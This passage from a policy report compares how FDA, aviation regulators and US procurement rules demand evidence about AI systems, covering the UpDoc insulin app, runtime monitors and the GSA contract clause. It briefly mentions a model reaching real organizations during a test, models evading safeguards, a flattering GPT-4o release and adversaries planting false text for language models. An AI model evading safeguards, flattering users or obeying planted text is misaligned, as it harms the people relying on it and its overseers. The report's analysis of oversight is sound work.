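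Developers have been fairly candid so far. Anthropic, for example, published unflattering results in its Opus 5.5 card. Lawsuits could make disclosures like this rarer. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. A company facing many such suits has a reason to publish only what the law requires.

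The chilling effect is therefore a good argument against punishing honest mistakes, but a weak one against punishing lies. It is also an argument for requiring developers to disclose more. If the law punishes false statements but not omissions, a cautious developer will say as little as possible. A device maker can't do this, because it must list its unresolved defects and state that it has omitted no material fact.

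## Machine learning inside certified aircraft and medical devices

Some of the device makers that sign these statements sell products built around a learned model, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from programmer-written rules. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of the FDA's public list, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI-enabled devices between September 1995 and the end of 2025. These devices are the closest precedent for using a general-purpose model in a high-stakes system, because a regulator could have refused to authorize each one. Most help radiologists with scans, but one of the newer ones talks to patients.

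### An insulin calculator that talks

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), an app from a Stanford startup of the same name. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by typing, speaking or chatting, and the app tells them how much insulin to take next. A clinician must prescribe the app and set the treatment plan.

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced its FDA clearance as the first for medical software that uses patient-facing large language models. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, cautioned in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement might refer to a newer file. The law firms Steptoe (*The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*) and McGuireWoods (*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*) link it to the December clearance, which is probably right. The FDA's published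 documents on K253281 do not mention a language model, so the public has only the company's word that the software uses one.

UpDoc used the 510(k) route and compared its app with the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator that the FDA cleared in February 2019. The comparison below comes mainly from UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter:

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
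|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Keypad or linked glucose meter | The same, plus voice and chat |
| Insulin products | 11 | 14 |
| Largest single dose change | 20 percent, or just under 30 percent for some increases | 20 percent, unless the clinician sets another limit |
| Time between increases | At least a week | 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin |
| Symptoms | Not recorded | Can change the dose or lock the app |
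| Preapproved change plan | No | Yes |

UpDoc lists conversation as a key difference between the devices, but the comparison table in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists only one difference, the supported insulins. The FDA evidently concluded that talking to the app raised no new kind of safety question, but it didn't publish its reasoning.

UpDoc's design helps explain the decision. Its cloud software has a Conversation Service, which collects the patient's information, and a Clinical Service. The software calculates the dose deterministically from the clinician's protocol, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Steptoe describes the language model as handling the conversation while a fixed algorithm handles the dosing.

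This prevents the model from inventing a dose, but it could still pass the wrong facts to the calculator, which Innolitics considers the main risk. If a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, a normal reading becomes a high one. If such errors led to an unnecessary increase in her insulin dose of 40 units, the default limit would hold the new dose to 48 units. At the shortest interval, three wrong increases in a row could bring it to about 69 units (40 × 1.2³) within a week. The maximum dose set by her clinician might stop the rise sooner.

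The app also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if she reports a symptom that her plan doesn't cover. But if she reports it by voice, the software must recognize the symptom correctly before this fixed safety rule can lock the app.

### Eighty-five days and no clinical trial

The FDA received UpDoc's submission on September 29, 2025, and cleared the device 85 days later. The d-Nav review took 202 days. UpDoc's narrow claim probably shortened its review, since the reviewers already knew the type of device and the arithmetic.

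UpDoc reported software, cybersecurity and human factors testing, but did no clinical testing for the submission. In the human factors studies, clinicians and patients with different levels of technical experience carried out the critical tasks. The FDA found that they could do so safely, but its summary does not give the number of participants or mistakes. The software file included a risk analysis and traceability from the intended use to the software's functions.

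Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes an earlier Stanford trial in which patients who used a voice-based system reached the right insulin dose sooner and controlled their blood sugar better than patients with standard care. The trial ended in December 2022, before UpDoc existed and before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it is stronger evidence for adjusting insulin by voice than for any current language model. Muoio's *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* reports a randomized trial of 181 patients for the older device. The FDA mentions neither trial in its UpDoc summary.

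### What UpDoc may change

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan. The FDA announces six categories of change in its summary but lists five, the same number as UpDoc:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting blood sugar;
- new insulin products and their dose ranges;
- dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates;
- the interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin;
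- new ways to supply the same data, such as another glucose sensor or voice commands.

Each new version must pass every test. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have typed, and unit conversions must have no errors. UpDoc can't use the plan to treat another disease or let the language model choose doses.

The fourth category suits a conventional app better than one with a language model. Adding Mandarin to a conventional app means translating its menus, but adding it to UpDoc also affects how reliably the software recognizes numbers and symptoms. Requiring every test to pass provides stronger evidence when there are more tests, and the FDA doesn't publish how many there are. Even 3,000 independent spoken readings in Mandarin without an error would still be consistent with about ten wrong readings a day among 10,000 patients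 who each report once.

Replacing the language model isn't on the published list. If the confidential plan doesn't cover it either, UpDoc would have to work through the FDA's usual questions about software changes and might need a new submission. UpDoc may face this soon, because AI companies regularly retire old models. Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc was using GPT-4 and models from Google, which are now several generations old.

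### UpDoc's file beside a system card

Innolitics lists what the public record leaves out about the language model, including its name, version, prompts and settings. FDA reviewers may have seen all of this in the confidential file. A system card has nearly the opposite strengths:

| What a reader can learn | UpDoc's public FDA record | A typical system card |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes | Almost anything the usage policy allows |
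| Identity of the model | Nothing | The model's name, occasionally the exact version |
| Performance of the model | No figures | Many pages of results |
| Limits on harm | The clinician's protocol, dose limits and the lock | Refusal training, filters and access rules |
| Permitted changes | Five categories with passing criteria | Usually nothing |
| Who decided it was acceptable | The FDA | The developer |

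A doctor choosing between UpDoc and a competitor can't find out from the FDA's documents how often either product misrecognizes a patient's speech. She could find hundreds of test results in a general-purpose model's system card, but probably none on recognizing spoken insulin doses.

UpDoc's marketing goes well beyond its FDA clearance, which covers insulin management. The company's June announcement describes AI agents that complete tasks autonomously for clinicians, order follow-up tests and document the care they provide. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but "FDA-cleared" doesn't mean that the agency tested all of them. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

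Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each product. The 510(k) route could make this easier, because the next company can compare its device with UpDoc instead of d-Nav. Each step might look small, although McGuireWoods points out that every clearance will depend on what the product does.

### Recalls and public summaries

UpDoc is too new to have much of a safety record, but researchers have studied AI-enabled devices as a group. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical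 validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8 percent) had been recalled. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. The raw figures again favor devices with clinical evidence:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
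|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6 percent) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8 percent) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2 percent) |

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product that combined software and hardware, they estimated a 3.7 percent risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Recall rates differed more by hardware, at 12.1 percent for products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1 percent for standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result.

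Clinical studies before approval don't prevent every recall. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. Those devices are inherently more dangerous than AI products, so comparing recall rates doesn't show that AI products are safer. Recalls are also a crude measure, because a device that misses 5 percent more tumors than expected may go unnoticed and never be recalled.

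Outsiders can often learn little from the FDA's public summaries about how AI-enabled devices were tested. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 devices. The study design was missing from 46.7 percent of the summaries, the sample size from 53.3 percent and demographic information from 95.5 percent. Only six devices had data from a randomized trial.

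Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) give their main finding in their title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They linked 34 of the devices to registered trials, most of which measured accuracy rather than patients' health. The count is probably too low, because they looked for trial registrations through links in FDA summaries and could have missed a trial like the one at Stanford. They also acknowledge that missing public evidence doesn't prove that the FDA did a poor job.

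The 1,227 summaries analyzed for *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* average about 11 pages, much shorter than a long system card. More pages wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess a device. UpDoc's summary, for example, names all 14 insulins but gives no error rate for speech, either overall or for patients with strong accents.

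FDA clearance of an AI-enabled device is good evidence that a regulator reviewed a specific claim, but much weaker evidence that the device improves patients' health. A buyer who needs to know whether it does would have to ask the maker for information beyond the public file.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned models. DO-178C relies on links from requirements to code, which a neural network doesn't have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, which draws much of its evidence from the data and the training process.

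To build a camera system that guides a light aircraft to a runway, for example, the developer first defines the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. These might include the distance and angle to the runway, the light, the weather and the runway surface. The developer then collects images that cover those conditions, checks the labels, and keeps separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. It records how it trained the network and measures the network's performance on the test set. Finally, it freezes the network, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because rounding numbers during the conversion can change the output.

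A reviewer can check whether there is enough data by dividing the operating conditions into a grid, which nobody can do for a general-purpose chatbot. With ten bands of distance, five angles, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and three runway surfaces, there are 3,000 combinations. At 100 images each, the developer needs 300,000 images, and the reviewer can look for combinations with no images.

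An FAA research project tried this approach on a neural network built by Daedalean, a Swiss company. The network found the runway in camera images and calculated the aircraft's position relative to it, so the pilot could see whether the aircraft was lined up. The FAA published the results in 2022, after test flights in Florida. The system was meant as a backup to other navigation aids, and the project did not certify it.

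EASA's formal rules are still proposals. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a framework for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that team with them (Level 2). The framework doesn't prepare the industry for more autonomous systems. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. When EASA presented its approach to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, its latest guidance paper was still a proposed edition (EASA, 2026).

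A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has been working since 2019 on a companion to DO-178C, labelled ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026.

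The draft treats the learned model, together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, as one component. The developer writes requirements for the component and its data, trains the model, and then implements it largely under existing software and hardware standards. The first edition concentrates on models that learn from labeled examples before they enter service. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the target for a separate analysis of reinforcement learning. This is a significant gap for anyone hoping to apply the standard to frontier models, because their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

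Freezing the model is central to certifying machine learning in aircraft and medical devices. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Test results can apply to a fixed network for as long as the operating conditions stay the same. If the network keeps learning in flight, it may no longer be the model that engineers tested.

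### Monitors and backups

Even a well-tested network will sometimes be wrong, so engineers add protection outside it. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and hands control to a simpler backup before the situation becomes dangerous. Engineers can build the monitor and backup from conventional software and certify them in the usual way.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement to protect human pilots. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The designers only needed a way to detect an approaching crash and a maneuver that avoids it, so they didn't have to predict every mistake a pilot could make.

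For the camera landing system, a monitor could compare the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and an altimeter, then switch to a backup that makes the aircraft climb away. Suppose the aircraft can sink below its safe path at 3 meters per second, the monitor needs one second to detect this and switch over, and the backup needs another four seconds to stop the descent at a steady rate. The aircraft would sink 3 meters in the first second and another 6 meters over the next four, at an average of 1.5 meters per second, so the monitor must start responding with at least 9 meters to spare.

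A monitor also reduces how reliable the network has to be. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in 100,000, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is one failure in 100 million hours, ten times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. A network that erred once in 10,000 hours would bring the rate down to the limit. A company can test for that error rate, but nobody could demonstrate one failure in a billion hours by testing the network alone.

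Multiplying the failure probabilities of the monitor and the network is valid only if their failures are independent. If both use the same camera, low sun could make them fail at the same time. Aviation guidelines also limit how far a developer can rely on the monitor. Where a failure could be catastrophic, a Level A monitor can allow the component it monitors to be developed less rigorously, but normally not below Level C. Level C still requires traceable detailed requirements, which is why the industry needs a separate standard for the network.

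An overly sensitive monitor will keep interrupting good landings, so pilots may turn the system off. The method also requires a safe fallback action. An aircraft can usually climb away, and UpDoc can lock and send the patient to a doctor.

### Which defense uses fit

UpDoc and the landing system use different designs. UpDoc keeps the learned model away from the dosing decision, while the landing system lets the network guide the aircraft until a monitor intervenes. In both cases, the reviewer judges a bounded function inside a system that someone designed to limit the model's mistakes. Some defense uses have this shape and others don't:

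| Use | Boundary and check | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Turning spoken maintenance reports into database entries | Fixed fields; the technician confirms each entry | Good |
| Guiding a drone to a prepared runway | Known conditions; a monitor can order a climb | Good |
| Marking vehicles in drone images | Known sensor and vehicle types; an analyst checks each mark | Partial |
| Summarizing intelligence reports | Known sources, but open-ended text; errors of omission are hard to spot | Partial |
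| Planning and carrying out a supply or cyber operation | The agent chooses its own steps and tools | Poor |

A bounded function can still be demanding. In test flights in 2022 and 2023, machine learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take control, but the Air Force reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The task was bounded because the agents controlled one aircraft with known flight limits, in reserved airspace, under rules that human pilots also follow in training.

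In combat, an AI system faces deliberate deception, which is mostly absent from the medical and civil aviation precedents. Diabetic patients have little reason to deceive UpDoc, but an enemy will camouflage vehicles, jam satellite navigation and plant false text for a language model to read. A drone that detects 95 percent of trucks in the test images may do much worse once the enemy learns what the model misses. The operating conditions for combat use would have to include such deception, and a buyer would have to keep retesting as the enemy adapts.

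Open-ended planning is harder still because a bad plan can consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose an agent schedules fuel deliveries for several bases. Every truck movement may be within its authority, but together they could leave one base without fuel. A monitor could catch this mistake by enforcing a rule that no base drops below three days' supply, but someone would have to anticipate this mistake and every other one. There is also no simple way to abandon the operation once trucks are on the road.

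Buyers can still limit what an agent can affect. Claude Mythos 5 could reach real organizations in the UK institute's test because the testers had left internet access on. An agent that can only read the fuel records and propose a schedule is much closer to a bounded function, especially if conventional software checks the schedule against the stocks and a person approves it.

Human approval works only if people have time to check each proposal. An officer who spends two minutes on each one needs nearly seven hours to review 200. If the agent produces 2,000 a day, the office will need ten officers, or most approvals will be a formality.

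## What US government contracts already ask of AI vendors

An office that wants a model for one of these jobs usually buys access from the developer or a reseller, and the contract determines what evidence the vendor must provide. US agencies buy AI under a White House memorandum, Pentagon guidance on applying it, a General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause, and several provisions of a defense authorization act, all in force as of December 2026. A Senate bill that would require more of the largest military vendors is only a proposal.

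### The White House memo

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

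The procurement rules followed on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, which issued the rules as memo M-26-04. The memo covers new solicitations and orders for language models. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

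An agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product;
- "model, system, and/or data cards";
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can also ask which training steps and standing instructions affect accuracy, what the filters block, and whether any of the development took place abroad. It can request the methods and results of bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, such as requests for the same speech for a Republican and for a Democrat. The agency can also ask a reseller what filters or further training it has added to another company's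 model, which would be useful to know about the military-tuned versions described earlier.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and few contracting offices could make much use of them. Under this advice, an agency could still ask for a checksum of the weights.

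Defense buyers have a large exemption because the memo doesn't apply to national security systems. By statute, these include systems used for intelligence, weapons, command and control of forces, and classified information. Routine business systems, such as unclassified payroll, don't count. The Army must follow the memo when it buys a chatbot for ordinary office work, but not when it buys a model for a classified network. Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to national security systems as far as practicable, and refers them to the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons.

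### When a false card becomes a false claim

Vought also tells agencies to state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, meaning they are important enough that breaking them can affect payment or end the contract. The stated purpose is to let an agency terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but the label can also help the government bring a case under the False Claims Act.

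Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 in response to suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

Suppose a vendor's card states that the vendor tested the exact version an agency will use, but the vendor knows it tested an earlier one. If the contract makes the card's accuracy material, each monthly invoice could be a false claim even if the price is correct, because the vendor is asking for payment while hiding that it broke a condition of the contract.

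In 2021, the defense contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the resulting False Claims Act case. An AI vendor that knew its published test results were wrong and kept billing the government would be in a similar position if the results mattered to the buyer.

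The Supreme Court explained what "mattered" means in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, died after a seizure. Many of the clinic's staff lacked the required licenses or supervision, but the clinic had billed Medicaid with codes that implied they were qualified. The Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out, at least if it makes specific statements about a service and the omission makes those statements misleading.

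But the Court also called the test for materiality "demanding". Labeling a requirement a condition of payment helps show that it is material but doesn't settle the question. The Court gave the example of a health contract that requires American-made staplers. A clinic that used foreign ones wouldn't commit fraud merely because the government had labeled the stapler rule a condition of payment. Conversely, a company that sells the government guns that don't shoot can't defend itself by saying the contract didn't specify that they must. If the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

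An agency that files a system card without reading it, or learns of an error in it and keeps paying, would therefore have trouble proving that the card mattered. It would have a much stronger case if it had used a specific test result to choose the vendor. Even then, the law would punish only deception, and a vendor that truthfully reported alarming results would have met a contract term that required only a card.

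### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after the March 11 deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions to its contracting officers in May.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, with three templates attached. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects the transparency requirements. The second is standard language listing the documents bidders must supply, and the third is language for the contract. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that the military services and defense agencies may tailor the wording to the context and risk of each purchase.

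With these templates, an office buying a model to summarize maintenance reports could ask for accuracy scores and skip the political prompt pairs. Vought's memo supports such choices, saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. But a hurried office can also choose little beyond the minimum. The third template at least puts the chosen requirements into the contract, where a contracting officer can enforce them.

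### The GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so its terms apply across much of the government. They also apply to defense offices that order through GSA, though the Pentagon's own contracts follow separate regulations.

GSA's first draft of its AI clause required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, welcomed the requirement's later removal. GSA published a second draft in June 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final text in late September as a "class deviation" from its regulations, which let contracting officers use it immediately. It took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

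The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and which handles government data. A contractor's internal use of AI is generally exempt. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe these duties:

| Event | What the vendor must do | Time |
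|---|---|---|
| A material change makes outputs more biased or less truthful, degrades performance, or weakens guardrails | Tell the government what changed and why, how it evaluated the change, and what negative effects it found | Within 7 calendar days of identifying the change |
| The vendor replaces or withdraws a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old model | At least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
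| An outside developer withdraws the model | Pass on the developer's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor | Notice within 5 business days |
| The vendor materially violates the clause | Notify the contracting officer | Within 72 hours |

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, which may be well after it takes effect. If a vendor adjusts a filter on March 1 and discovers on March 20 that the model now refuses fewer dangerous requests, its notice is due on March 27, and by then the agency will have used the weakened system for almost four weeks. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week, so a notice sent on the last permitted day could have arrived after the withdrawal.

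The June draft went further, requiring 30 days' written notice before a vendor made a material change such as adding or replacing a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The issued clause seems to have replaced this requirement with the testing window, which has a weaker guarantee. Zava warns buyers not to read "reasonable efforts" as a promise of access. If the vendor does provide access, the window is long enough for useful tests, such as the one on 3,000 maintenance summaries outlined earlier.

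The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. It can test the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for the agency's users, which avoids the risk of testing a variant that differs from the final product. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. But the clause doesn't require any agency to test, and an agency without its own test cases will get little from the right to do so.

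The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problems. For agents, the vendor must provide a summary of any steps the system records, such as which sources it consulted and which model handled a request. The clause states that the summary isn't a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning.

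GSA capped vendors' liability for the cost of decommissioning a system at 25 percent of the affected order's value if the government terminates the contract for cause.

### Why vendors objected

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose platforms run other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the draft entirely. Palantir called it irrational to make a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and argued that GSA lacked the authority to write a government-wide rule and that the terms conflicted with normal commercial practice.

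The last point has some legal force, because a 1994 law requires agencies to buy commercial products on customary commercial terms as far as practicable. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), companies that sell commercial products to the government objected that they couldn't guarantee another company's model was neutral, or force the developer to disclose the model's intermediate steps.

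Nvidia was worried about open models, whose publishers may never deal with the government or see its data. It argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model. GSA largely accepted this. In the issued clause, the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them.

GSA's spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicate compliance work and make the clause more workable commercially. That aim is sensible because an agency gains nothing from a promise the vendor can't keep. But the vendors' argument also shows how evidence gets lost between companies. An aircraft maker has to answer the FAA's questions about its flight computer even if a supplier wrote the software. A reseller of a frontier model may have only the developer's public card to offer, and Vought accepts in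 his memo that vendors further from the developer will have less information.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The 18-page Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would place stricter duties on the Pentagon's biggest AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8, 2026. If Congress doesn't enact it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

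The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. All four would meet the threshold if it applies to a contract's maximum value, but perhaps not if it applies only to money the Pentagon has committed.

Covered companies would report:

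- their security measures, and who has access to the model weights and training;
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorized access involving their models or data;
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or behaved in other worrying ways.

A company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. At least once every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information it had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

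Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needs this information to stop insider threats while adversaries try to steal American technology. Gillibrand warned more broadly that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful AI without commonsense guardrails.

The certification resembles the statement an aircraft applicant makes to the FAA, and a company that certifies falsely could be prosecuted. But the certification would cover the company's disclosures, not whether a particular model is fit for a particular job. A company could also release and withdraw a model between two certifications.

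### Defense authorization acts

The AI provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed into law in December 2025, mostly instruct the Pentagon rather than vendors. Section 1513 calls for a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, which it can write into its contracts. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to exclude models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers.

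Section 1533 has the most to do with assurance evidence. It sets up a team from across the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, due by June 2027. If the team specifies what a vendor must show for each kind of use, the Pentagon will have something like DO-178C's objectives. A general questionnaire would give program offices only about as much guidance as the October templates did.

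### The four features in each instrument

| Instrument | Status | Traceability | Configuration control | Independent review | Legal accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 and the Pentagon templates | In force | None | Agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures | None required | Material terms; termination |
| GSA clause | In force | Records of an agent's steps | Notice of harmful changes; testing window | Government may test | Duty to report violations; termination |
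| 2026 authorization act | In force; assessment framework due in 2027 | Not yet set | Not yet set | Assessment by a Pentagon team | Depends on later contract terms |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Proposed | None | Disclosures recertified every 90 days | None by outsiders | Certification by the company |

The contract requirements are weakest on traceability. An agent's activity record shows what the system did, which would help an investigator after an accident. But it doesn't link a hazard to a safeguard and a test, so it can't show beforehand that someone had considered the hazard.

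Configuration control is stronger, at least in the GSA clause, but the vendor decides whether a change is material and harmful. An aircraft developer must document its analysis even when it concludes that a change affects nothing important. Under the GSA clause, a vendor that overlooks a side effect sends no notice, and the agency may never learn that the system changed.

### A card with no passing grade

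M-26-04 requires a card but largely leaves open what the card must prove, which is a common criticism of the memo. It specifies no test, minimum score or version that the card must cover. OpenAI could submit its long card for GPT-6.2 Astra, another vendor could submit two pages, and both would meet the minimum. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it bars no model and only requires information.

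Lawfare notes that the FDA is reportedly using a language model to support its reviews of clinical protocols, the plans for medical trials. A general-purpose card identifies the model but probably won't report how often it overlooks a dangerous dose in a trial plan, or how many such errors the FDA would accept. The FDA would have to define the use, the conditions and the acceptable risk itself, then test the model against them.

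A low minimum is reasonable because vendors already have most of these documents, so small companies can comply cheaply, and because any test the White House had chosen in December 2025 might be too easy for current models. Agencies can also use the disclosures to compare bids. The FAA doesn't prescribe every test either, but it agrees on the objectives with the applicant in advance. M-26-04 leaves that step to thousands of contracting offices, few of which have anyone who can evaluate a system card critically.

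### Political bias and safety

Critics also complain that the rules target political bias more than safety. This is true of M-26-04, which says that requests for further information should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. An office that wanted evidence about cyberattacks or sabotage would need another basis for requesting it.

The principles overlap with safety. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should say that a maintenance record is illegible rather than invent an inspection date, which is also the safer behavior. A separate White House memo from April 2025, M-25-21, requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. That memo, too, exempts national security systems.

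This criticism fits the GSA clause less well. The clause's official title refers to the "basic safeguarding" of data, and GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles after the second round of comments. Vendors must now report weaker guardrails as well as greater bias, and the government can test for safety. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually.

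Some of the political language survived. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that she didn't know what the phrase meant. Vendors don't know either, so they can't design a test for it, and a court would struggle to decide whether a vendor had lied about whether its model produced such content.

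The exemption is a bigger problem for defense buyers than the emphasis on bias. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks. M-26-04 would require the Pentagon to request a card for a chatbot that drafts unclassified office emails, but would only encourage it to request one for a model on those networks that helps plan an operation.

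## Which certification features defense buyers could require

A defense office that puts a model on a classified network has to write most of its evidence requirements itself. It can draw on forms and standards that the Pentagon has used for decades to order safety documents from builders of aircraft, ships and missiles. Those forms and standards work less well for a language model that the vendor developed with its own money and also sells to the public.

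### How the Pentagon orders documents

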